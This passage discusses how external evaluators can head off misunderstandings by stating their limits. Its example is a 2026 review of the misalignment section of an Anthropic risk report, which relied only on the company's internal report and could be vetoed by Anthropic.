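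Evaluators can at least prevent misunderstandings by stating their limits at the start. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, open by saying that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, that their review is "relatively lightweight" and that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Readers then know that the review can confirm or challenge the company's reasoning, but that the reviewers did not test the models for it.
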